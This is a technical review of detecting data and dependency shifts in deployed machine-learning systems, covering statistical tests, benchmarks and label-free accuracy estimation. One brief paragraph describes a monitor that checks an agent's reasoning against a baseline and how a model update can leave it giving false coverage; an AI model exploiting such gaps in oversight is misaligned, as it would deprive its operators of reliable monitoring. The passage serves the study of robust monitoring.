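# Detecting shifts in a learned system's environment and software dependencies before its performance falls

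## What can change around a deployed system, and what early detection means

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. Examples include a spam filter, a model that scores loan applications, and a language model that books travel through other companies' websites. The builders fit the system to past cases, test it on other cases they held back, and then deploy it on new ones. The test results stay informative only while the new cases resemble the old ones and the systems around the model behave as they did during the test. Neither condition lasts, because customers change their habits, suppliers rename columns in tables, and a company that rents out a language model over the internet may replace it overnight.

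Operators mostly learn of such changes from bad results. Early detection means learning of them sooner, from the data and the software. It raises three questions that people often confuse: whether something changed, whether the change does harm, and whether the system itself detected the change or only a separate monitoring tool did. For example, a spam filter may start receiving a lot of mail in a new language and still sort it well, so the change does no harm.

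### How data can shift

Write x for the inputs (for a spam filter, the text and sender of a message) and y for the outcome that the system predicts (spam or wanted). The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) describes how common each kind of message is, and P(y | x) is the chance that a message with a given content is spam. P(y) is the overall share of spam, and P(x | y) describes what spam and wanted mail each look like. A distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution behind the data the builders used and the one behind the data the system now receives. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the usual definitions, which classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

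In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays put. A firm opens an office in Lisbon and a third of its mail now arrives in Portuguese, but any given message is as likely to be spam as it was before. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays put: a spam campaign raises the share of spam from 10 to 40 per cent with more of the same sort of message. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), in the strict version with P(x) unchanged. The staff sign up for a trade newsletter that they used to throw away, and a message that was junk last month is now wanted. (Many authors write "drift" for "shift".)

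Most models estimate P(y | x), which concept shift changes directly and label shift changes through Bayes' theorem. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 20 per cent of spam and 5 per cent of wanted mail. When 10 per cent of all mail is spam, a message containing the word is spam with probability 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.045), or about 31 per cent. When 40 per cent of all mail is spam, the probability rises to about 73 per cent. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes using this arithmetic to correct the filter's output when the new share of spam is known. The same correction does not work for concept shift, because the relation between x and y has changed in an unknown way.

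*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that a single change can satisfy the definitions of both covariate and label shift, and removes the overlap by counting a change as covariate shift only if P(x | y) changes. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish label shift from covariate shift using the data alone, which is a harder problem for anyone monitoring a live system. In the spam campaign, for instance, the mix of incoming messages also changes, so a detector that looks only at messages will report a change but cannot identify which kind it is.

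### When the machinery changes instead

A dependency shift is a change in software, hardware, a data feed, a tool or a hosted model that the system relies on. These shifts can occur at layers ranging from the data source to the instructions a language model receives.

| Layer | What it supplies | A change that can come without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Input values from another team or company | A temperature field switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius |
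| Library | Ready-made code, for example to resize images | A new release rounds pixel values differently |
| Compiler | Machine instructions made from source code | An optimisation reorders additions and alters the last digits |
| Hardware | Sensors and processors | A replacement camera takes darker pictures |
| Tool interface | Names and descriptions through which a language model calls other programs | The parameter "date" becomes "start_date" |
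| Hosted model | Answers from a model on a provider's computers | The provider swaps the model behind an unchanged address |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before each user's request | An operator adds a line asking for shorter answers |

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued from experience at Google that dependencies on data are harder to track than dependencies on code. Compilers can trace which code calls which, but comparable tools for data were rare. Even an upstream improvement can do damage, a problem they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If an input signal has always read too high, a model trained on it will have adjusted to the error, and a silent correction will make its predictions less accurate.

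A library has a version number, and a team can stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that a hosted model can change without a new version or address. In 2025, for example, bugs degraded Claude Sonnet 4 while its interface stayed the same. In their small trial, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they took as a possible sign of an unannounced change. They may be right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary randomness would explain the result just as well.

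The evidence is cleaner when researchers make the change themselves. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (October 2026) changed only the text that presents the tools to the model. They renamed parameters, left outdated examples in the descriptions and added similar-looking tools to the list. The users' requests stayed the same, and every original tool worked as before. Of 200 requests, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B handled 45 correctly before the changes but incorrectly afterward. The researchers invented the edits, but six of the 11 real changelog entries they examined from Notion and Stripe matched the same kinds of edit.

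A dependency can change while the outside world stays the same, yet the data can look just as if the world had changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls. People may really be listening less, and since inactive users are more likely to leave, more of them will. Alternatively, the join that matches users to their listening events may have failed. Some identifiers no longer match and the pipeline fills the gaps with zeros, but the subscribers are as active and loyal as before. The first case may call for retraining the model, and the second for repairing a table.

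Mistaking a failed join for a real change in behaviour can lead to a large error in estimating performance. The researchers tried a standard method that estimates a model's current performance without new outcomes by reweighting old cases until their inputs resemble the new ones. When behaviour had truly changed, the estimate of the F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) was off by 0.01 on average. When the join had failed, it was off by 0.16, which was worse than the error of 0.09 from assuming that performance had not changed.

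### Why ordinary monitoring lags

Operators already monitor online services in several ways. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, recommends four measurements above all: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how much of the machines' capacity is in use). Most teams add uptime, the share of time the service is reachable. For a learned system, they may also compute accuracy from time to time on labelled cases, whose true outcomes are known.

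None of the four reveals a wrong answer that arrives promptly and in the right format. Google warns that even an ordinary web server can return a success code with the wrong content, which only an end-to-end test will catch. Learned systems normally fail this way. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and industry. Teams in six of the seven sessions tracked statistics of their models' predictions, such as the share of positive predictions, but teams in only four tracked what happened afterwards. The paper also cites a survey in which 77 per cent of respondents had either no monitoring tool or one built in-house.

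Measuring accuracy would show whether a deployed system's performance has fallen, but the true labels this requires often arrive late, and in some applications they never arrive. A bank may confirm a fraud only after a customer disputes the charge, and a loan may default months after approval. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards agency NIST, lists missing high-quality labels among the main barriers to checking that a system still works as intended.

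Averaging performance over all cases also delays detection. If accuracy on a group that makes up 2 per cent of cases falls from 95 to 60 per cent, and nothing else changes, overall accuracy drops only from 95 to 94.3 per cent, which could pass for normal weekly variation. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports that an averaged performance score stayed nearly level as the first COVID-19 cases appeared among a hospital's chest X-rays. Average latency has the same weakness, since one request in a hundred can take five seconds even when the average is 100 milliseconds.

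### Four dates

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses a model to block fraudulent card payments. The company that supplies its payment data starts reporting amounts in cents instead of euros, one batch of banks at a time.

| Date | Moment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Change | The first 2 per cent of payments arrive in cents |
| 6 March | Alarm | A detector finds that recent amounts differ from the reference sample |
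| 17 March | Performance fall | Enough banks have switched for the model's error rate to rise measurably |
| 9 April | Discovery by users | Customers complain about charges they never made |

The reference sample is a set of data recorded when the system was known to work. Detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm, here three days. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the first measurable fall in performance, here eleven days. If the alarm had come on 20 March, the delay would have been 17 days and the lead time minus three days, though the shop would still have known about the problem 20 days before its customers did.

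Nobody at the shop knows on 17 March that performance has fallen. The staff can identify that date only after the disputed charges from mid-March have come in, so people calculate lead time in hindsight or in a test where they control the change. Lead time also depends on how the harm develops. If the supplier had switched every bank on 3 March, errors would have jumped that day, and no detector watching the payments could have had a positive lead time. Detecting the change quickly would still have spared the shop five weeks of losses.

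### The vocabulary of statistical testing

New data always differ a little from old data, so a detector has to distinguish a real change from random sampling variation. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed and both samples come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is commonly misread as the probability that nothing has changed.

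A permutation test calculates the p-value by shuffling values between the two samples. Suppose the reference sample holds four order values of 11, 12, 14 and 15 euros, and the new sample holds 16, 18, 19 and 21. The means differ by 5.5. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and each of the 70 ways to divide the eight numbers into two groups of four is equally likely. Only two divisions give a difference of 5.5 or more in either direction, the actual one and the same one with the groups swapped, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With larger samples, a computer tries a few thousand random shuffles instead of every possible division.

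Many detectors raise an alarm when the p-value drops below 0.05. The false alarm rate, which is how often a detector reports a change when none has occurred, is then 5 per cent per test. One test a day produces about 18 false alarms a year. Twenty independent tests a day, one for each input, produce at least one false alarm on 64 per cent of days. People start ignoring alarms well before they become this frequent. Google recounts that the team behind Bigtable, one of its storage systems, was overwhelmed by alerts and often missed the problems that affected users.

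Power is the probability that the detector raises an alarm when a change of a given size has occurred, and it depends heavily on sample size. If the share of Portuguese mail rises from 5 to 8 per cent, a standard test at the 0.05 level detects the rise about 23 per cent of the time with 200 messages in each sample, and about 97 per cent of the time with 2,000. With a very large sample, the test will also detect differences too small to matter, so a tiny p-value is not evidence of harm.

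AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of false cases wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. If two frauds score 0.9 and 0.6 and three honest payments score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the fraud scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

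AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay flat through a serious failure. If all five scores halve, AUROC is still 0.83, but a shop that blocks payments scoring above 0.5 now blocks neither fraud. Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate detectors, with changed and unchanged periods as the two groups.

### A monitor that detects, a system that notices

In the shop's case, an outside monitor compared two sets of numbers and alerted a person, while the fraud model went on scoring cents as if they were euros. As the word is used here, a system "notices" a change only if it alters its own behaviour in response to the discrepancy, by checking the value again, asking someone, falling back on a safer procedure or stopping, and the fraud model did none of these. Whether a system can notice a change is hardly a question for most classifiers, but it is for an agent, a language model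 that pursues a task over many steps by using tools or a computer, because an agent could in principle compare what a tool returned with what it had reason to expect.

In the experiment with altered tool descriptions, Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a validator, a separate program that checks each tool call against the current interface and gives the model a list of errors. After the changes, Qwen3.5-9B got 59 per cent of the 200 requests right. Running the same prompt a second time raised this to 61 per cent, and telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the available tools raised it to 62.5 per cent. With the validator's specific errors and a constrained second attempt, the model reached 79.5 per cent. Once the validator identified its mistakes, the model could correct many that it had not found itself. This is one small model, and a stronger one might find more of its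 mistakes without help.

Outside monitors have dependencies too. *Recursive Governance* (2026) considers a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a stored baseline. When the provider releases a new model, the baseline becomes outdated, and the monitor may then raise spurious alarms or, worse, give a false sense of coverage. The paper proposes suspending the agent until its operators have built a new baseline.

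This kind of validator also catches only calls that break the interface's rules, so it misses a believable but wrong number returned by a tool. Agents seem to have trouble catching such errors too. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kraishan injected faults into tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

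## Comparing incoming data with a reference sample

A tool call can be checked against a published interface, but incoming data such as payments or X-rays has no such specification, so the closest substitute is a reference sample. Checking new cases against the sample one at a time catches unusual cases but misses a change in the mix. Suppose a company validates an eye-screening program on images from twenty hospitals, and the program then runs mostly in the hospital with the worst camera. Every new image resembles something in the reference sample, but the typical image is of lower quality. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, conclude that outlier detection is unsuitable for finding such changes and that a monitor has to compare groups of cases.

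### From raw data to an alarm

The team picks a reference sample, usually from the data on which it validated the model, and collects a window of new cases, such as the latest 500. It reduces each case to a few numbers, runs a two-sample test on the two sets of numbers, and raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a threshold. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require the true outcomes of the new cases. Without those outcomes, however, it cannot detect a strict concept shift, which leaves both the inputs and the model's outputs unchanged.

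Detectors differ mostly in how they reduce the number of values to be tested. With a table of 14 columns, a team can skip the reduction and test each column separately. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and testing each one is slow and has little statistical power.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses such inputs. Its encoder φ turns the input x into a short code, and its decoder ψ reconstructs an approximation of x from that code. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖². The team then discards the decoder and compares the codes of old and new images.

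The deployed model itself reduces each case to one probability per class. Black-box shift detection, which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018 to detect label shift, compares those probabilities. If a spam filter catches 90 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 10 per cent of wanted mail, a rise in spam from 10 to 40 per cent of all mail increases the share of messages it flags from 18 to 42 per cent. A poor filter, which catches 55 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 45 per cent of wanted mail, would flag 46 per cent of messages before the rise and 49 per cent after it. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021), Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt prove more generally that as a model's predictions approach random guessing, some label shifts leave almost no trace in its outputs.

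A domain classifier is a second model that learns to tell old data from new. The team labels reference cases 0 and new cases 1, trains the classifier on half of each, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should do no better than guessing. On 200 held-out cases, guessing gets 115 or more right about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high suggests a shift. The classifier also ranks the cases by how typical they are of the new data, so an investigator can start with the highest-ranked ones. The team has to retrain the classifier for every window of new data, and cannot use the training cases in the test.

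### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time. For any value z, let F_ref(z) be the share of reference values at or below z, and F_new(z) the same share in the new window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose the online shop's reference sample holds payments of 12, 18, 25, 40 and 60 euros. The new window holds 15, 22, 1,900, 3,100 and 4,500 because some of the banks have switched to cents. At z = 25, three of the five old payments and two of the five new ones lie at or below z, a gap of 0.2. The largest gap is 0.6, at z = 60, where the shares are 1.0 and 0.4. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten payments into two groups of five, 90 produce a gap of at least 0.6, so the p-value is 0.36 and the test raises no alarm. Three amounts are a hundred times too large, but the test uses only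 the order of the values, so replacing 4,500 with 61 would not change the result. With 20 payments in each sample and the same gap, the p-value would be about 0.001.

A system with K inputs needs K tests, and the chance of a false alarm grows with each. Under the Bonferroni correction, the team raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the false alarm rate it will accept. For α = 0.05 and 14 inputs, the threshold is 0.0036. The correction keeps the overall rate at or below α however the inputs depend on one another, but it reduces the power to detect shifts when the inputs carry overlapping information. For example, a two-class model's two probabilities add up to one, so both KS tests give the same result and the correction halves the threshold unnecessarily.

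Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt set the p-value threshold from the data instead of using the Bonferroni correction. They split the old data at random 100 times, ran the detector on the two parts each time, and took the value below which 5 per cent of the p-values fell. For two-class models, this threshold averaged 0.089, compared with the Bonferroni value of 0.025.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing inputs one at a time also misses changes in how they go together. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all of them at once, by way of a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

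k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for distant ones. The width σ determines what counts as distant, and *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) gives the common rule of thumb, which is to use the median distance between all pairs of cases. If X and X′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and Y and Y′ from the new one, then

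MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

where E denotes an average. The formula sets the similarity within each group against the similarity between the groups. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose payments have two features, size (0 for small, 1 for large) and time (0 for day, 1 for night). In the reference data, half are small daytime payments (0, 0) and half are large night-time ones (1, 1). In the new data, half are small night-time payments (0, 1) and half are large daytime ones (1, 0). Half of all payments are still small and half are still made by day, so the KS statistic is zero for both features. Let σ = 1. Two random reference payments are identical half the time, with similarity 1, and differ in both features the other half, with similarity e⁻¹ = 0.368. The average similarity is therefore 0.684 within the reference data,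 and likewise within the new data. A reference payment and a new one always differ in exactly one feature, with similarity e^(−1/2) = 0.607. MMD² is therefore 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.15, so an MMD test would detect the change with a large enough sample.

The team estimates the three averages in MMD from its samples and obtains a p-value by shuffling cases between the samples. Computation grows with the square of the sample size. The test's power also tends to fall as the number of features rises, so teams usually compress images before applying MMD. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines this loss of power.

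### "Failing Loudly"

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the first broad comparison of these choices on images. They used the standard collections MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. To simulate shifts in the test images, they added noise at three strengths; rotated, moved and enlarged images; removed examples of one class; and made adversarial changes, which are tiny edits that cause a classifier to err. Most changes affected 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images. The window ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, and every test used a 5 per cent significance level. The table gives the percentage of simulated shifts that each combination detected.

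| What the test compared | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probabilities, KS | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Code from an untrained autoencoder, KS | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Code from an untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

Black-box shift detection performed best overall, even on changes that did not resemble label shift. Separate KS tests performed about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers because the Bonferroni correction is so severe. A team with a working classifier needs almost nothing else to use black-box shift detection.

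Detection rates varied widely around the averages. Using the model's outputs, the tests caught 54 per cent of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to catch the same share of small ones. A window of 100 images revealed a change 25 per cent of the time when it affected only a tenth of the images, and 64 per cent of the time when it affected all of them. The tests almost never detected mild noise, whatever the sample size. They also found a difference between MNIST's official training and test images, although the split had been assumed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. This difference was harmless, but determining whether a shift does harm requires separate methods.

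### What later comparisons changed

The ranking of methods depends on which shifts the experimenters inject, and later work has mostly overturned the idea that one method is best overall. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) repeated the benchmark in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, using automated software that trains the best domain model it can find in five minutes. Replacing the model's yes-or-no answers with a continuous score raised detection at 500 images from 51 to 61 per cent. Trained on raw pixels, their test caught 87 per cent of shifts at 10,000 images, more than black-box detection did. For medium noise at that size, it caught 83 per cent from pixels and 13 per cent from the classifier's outputs. A good classifier learns to ignore noise, so its outputs show little sign of it. Testing the outputs still worked better in small windows and when a class was missing.

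The ranking of methods also changed on tabular data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt tried ten kinds of shift on 21 datasets. With 1,000 rows, KS tests on the raw columns were right 69 per cent of the time, the domain classifier 66 per cent, and black-box detection, which tests the model's outputs, 54 per cent. Their models were random forests trained on only 1,000 rows, so weak predictions may explain part of the gap. Testing outputs still worked best when the researchers removed part of the largest class. Combining raw columns with outputs, and setting the threshold from the data, raised accuracy to 75 per cent.

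The same division is sharper in medical imaging. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) resampled X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs to change the share of sick patients, the patients' sex or the scanner. Tests on outputs were best at detecting changes in disease prevalence, but they detected fewer than 5 per cent of the shifts in patient sex on chest X-rays. With 250 mammography exams, they detected 25 per cent of the scanner changes. MMD on image features detected at least 80 per cent of these scanner changes when the features came from a trained network, but it missed more than half of the prevalence shifts. The best features came from networks trained without labels, even when the training images were everyday photographs, because a network trained to find pneumonia discards much of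 what distinguishes one scanner from another. With 1,000 images, the two tests run together with a joint correction detected more than 80 per cent of nearly every kind of shift.

The next step was to identify the kind of shift. The program estimates the new disease prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the reference set to match, and compares image features again. If the difference has disappeared, it reports a label shift. With 500 images, it correctly identified about 85 per cent of prevalence shifts. The earlier result that data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift still holds, because a change in the images could in principle look the same as a change in prevalence, though changes of scanner or patient group in these datasets rarely did.

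Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, found that the domain classifier detected shifts best in tests on 130,486 retinal photographs. After training on 500 images, it detected every shift towards lower image quality in windows of 500 images. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a shift to exclusively female patients 79 per cent of the time, and the other methods failed to detect that shift. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but it is fairly plain in a chest X-ray. This probably explains why Roschewitz and colleagues could detect a change in patients' sex in chest X-rays with 250 images.

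### Aerial images in 2026

On a drone, a warning of a shift is of little use if it arrives after the flight. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (November 2026), Almansour and Tonguz trained three image classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on two others, which differ in geography and in how the images were made. On the harder collection, accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent for ResNet-18, a small older network, and from 98.8 to 91.5 per cent for ViT-B/16, a transformer.

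They then ran detectors from two open-source libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with window size. The Cramér-von Mises test, which is related to KS but sums the squared gaps along the whole curve, was already reliable at 16 images with ResNet-18. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, needed many more images. The same KS test ran faster in one library than in the other. The main results cover only shifted windows. Without the false alarm rate on unshifted windows, a reader cannot tell whether a detector is sensitive to shift or raises alarms too readily.

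Methods that judge each image separately avoid the wait for a full window. Six such methods from a third library, PyTorch-OOD, took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, but their AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.77. With thresholds that caught 95 per cent of true cases, they wrongly flagged 83 to 88 per cent of the other images.

### Windows that are too small or too large

Many companies, especially lenders, monitor their data with the population stability index (PSI). It sorts values into bins, usually ten, and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) across the bins. A common rule is to raise an alarm when PSI exceeds 0.2. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records in which nothing changed. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with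 300 or more. Small samples trigger false alarms because, with ten bins and n new records, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 records. Singh also monitored 14 columns at once, which gave more chances for a false alarm.

The KS test raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected up to 90 per cent of the days with a large shift in age. MMD hardly ever detected that shift. One census column has values in the hundreds of thousands, and Singh does not mention rescaling the data during preparation, so distances in that column may have outweighed a 20-year change in age. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction cut false alarms substantially, but the counts in the detailed results are the same with and without it.

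With large samples, the KS test can raise an alarm over differences too small to matter. With n values in each sample, the test at the 5 per cent level raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 0.086 for 500 values and 0.0019 for a million, and almost any two months of real data differ by the latter amount. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) repeats the advice of Evidently, a popular monitoring library, to switch to the Wasserstein distance above a thousand cases. This is the average distance the old values would have to move to match the new ones. It measures the size of a change in the data's own units, such as euros or degrees, and someone who knows the application then has to decide how large a change matters.

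The same formula shows why the test can miss a change in a small group. If 2 per cent of cases change completely and the rest stay the same, the gap cannot exceed about 0.02, and the test needs about 9,200 cases in each sample to detect it. Comparing just five new cases from that group with five old ones could give a p-value of 0.008. But the team has to know which group to test, and each additional group tested requires a stricter significance threshold.

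### Expected changes and the wrong reference

Two-sample tests assume that every case in a sample is an independent draw from one distribution. Images from a wildlife camera violate this assumption because they depend on the time of day. If the reference sample contains day and night images but the current window contains only night images, an ordinary test raises an alarm every night. Food orders pose the same problem because they vary with the weather. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, observe that teams often respond by making the detector less sensitive, which also hides the changes they care about.

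Their alternative attaches a context, such as the hour, to each case and applies a version of MMD within contexts. For each context in the new window, it estimates how far new images differ from old ones with the same context, then averages those differences over the window. An owl at noon therefore counts as a change, but an owl at night does not. Ordinary shuffling would break the link between context and period and give the wrong p-value, so the method relabels each case as old or new with the probability that its context implies. The method works only for contexts that the team has named and that the reference sample covers. If the reference ends in October, for example, the team cannot use it to judge whether a snowy image is normal for January.

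A reference sample drawn from a year of data would cover the seasons but might include a period when a sensor was already failing, and the detector would then treat the fault as normal. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study at two British hospital trusts, set quotas of about 400 chest X-rays each for groups defined by age, sex, season, type of view and other traits. Quotas guarantee coverage, but they also make rare groups more common in the sample than in the daily data, so a team would have to reweight the sample before comparing the two directly.

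Shuffling related cases individually can produce too many false alarms. One mammography exam, for example, usually yields four images, which resemble one another more than images of different patients do. Shuffling them individually treats them as independent evidence, so Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole exams between the samples.

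## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels

A two-sample test can detect a change in the inputs, but accuracy may stay the same after such a change, and it may fall when the inputs haven't changed. Suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model predicts y = x. If P(y = x) falls from 0.95 to 0.55 while P(x) stays fixed, the model's accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 55 per cent, barely better than chance. The distributions of its predictions and confidence scores stay the same, because both depend only on x. A detector that sees only unlabelled data and has a 5 per cent false alarm rate will therefore detect the fall just 5 per cent of the time, however many cases it examines.

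Using the model's outputs in more elaborate ways doesn't help. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) similarly proves, for models that rank company shares, that if only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no combination of scores computed from the inputs can detect the change better than chance. This holds even when the scores come from a second model trained to predict the first one's errors. Amoukou and colleagues proposed a detector that uses such a model in 2024, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). It can work only while the errors follow the pattern the second model learned, so it can't work in the example above.

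Every method of estimating accuracy without new labels has to assume something about how labels relate to inputs in the new data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine a model's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions leave a single possible P(y | x), the probability of each label given an input, for the new data.

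The estimated accuracy also depends on which kind of shift the operator assumes. Suppose the spam filter used to sort 90 per cent of both spam and wanted mail correctly, and the operator knows only that 10 per cent of mail used to be spam and that the share of flagged messages has since risen from 18 to 42 per cent. Under label shift, the extra flags come from more spam of the same sort, and the filter is still 90 per cent accurate. Under covariate shift, half of flagged messages are still spam and 98.8 per cent of unflagged ones are still wanted, so accuracy falls to 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.988, or about 78 per cent.

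### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier's confidence in a case is the highest probability it gives to any class. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in 80 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 0.8. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. A neural network that is calibrated on familiar data is seldom calibrated on new kinds of data.

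Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts cases instead of averaging probabilities. ATC sets a confidence threshold on labelled cases held back from training so that the share of those cases below it equals the model's error rate on them. The share of new cases below that threshold is the estimated error rate on the new data.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten labelled cases right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.70 leaves two cases below it, which matches the number of errors, though those two cases need not be the ones the model got wrong. If four of the next ten unlabelled cases fall below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 60 per cent.

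ATC assumes that the counts still match in the new data. In the example with x and y, the confidence never changes, so ATC would report 95 per cent accuracy throughout. The method can work with an overconfident model if the model is overconfident in the same way on old and new data, because the threshold is set from real errors. It fails when the relation between confidence and correctness changes in the new data. If a new scanner prints a mark that a model treats as a sign of disease, the model may give wrong diagnoses with a confidence of 0.97, and ATC will count them all as correct. Garg and colleagues describe a milder failure in a model with two input features, where narrowing the range of the more reliable feature was enough to make ATC overestimate accuracy.

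They also rescaled each model's confidence to fit the old labelled data. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this cut the error of the plain average-confidence estimate from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points, and that of ATC from 2.1 to 0.8. But confidence calibrated on old data may not be calibrated on new data, and on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures the same rescaling raised ATC's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

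The accuracy estimates were much worse when familiar classes contained new subtypes, such as when a model trained on some dog breeds was tested on others. On a set of 17 animal classes, ATC was off by 4.2 points when the subtypes stayed the same and by 11.4 when they were new. On 26 classes of objects, its error with new subtypes was 18.3 points. The other methods in the comparison had even larger errors, but an operator can't use an estimate that may be off by 18 points to detect a five-point fall in accuracy.

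### Detecting harm through disagreement

One of those other methods trains the same network twice from different random starting points and uses their disagreement rate as an estimate of the error rate. On the new animal subtypes, the estimate was off by 23.5 points, presumably because two networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) later introduced Detectron, which deliberately trains new classifiers to contradict the deployed model on new cases while agreeing with it on its training data. With m new cases, each contradiction has a weight of 1/(m + 1), so all of them together count for less than a single agreement on the training data. If the training data determine how to classify the new cases, the new classifiers will rarely disagree with the deployed model. If they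 disagree often, equally good models give conflicting answers on those cases, and the deployed model's answers have little support. The method assumes that P(y | x) is fixed, which excludes the opening example. Every check also requires the original training data and a new round of training, which is awkward in a hospital that may not keep patient records for this purpose.

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) avoids both requirements. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train the monitored model with a last layer that gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The model predicts the class with the highest average probability. To get an alternative set of predictions, D3M draws scores at random from these ranges, converts them to probabilities and draws a class for each case.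 It compares the model with 5,000 random variants that share its earlier layers.

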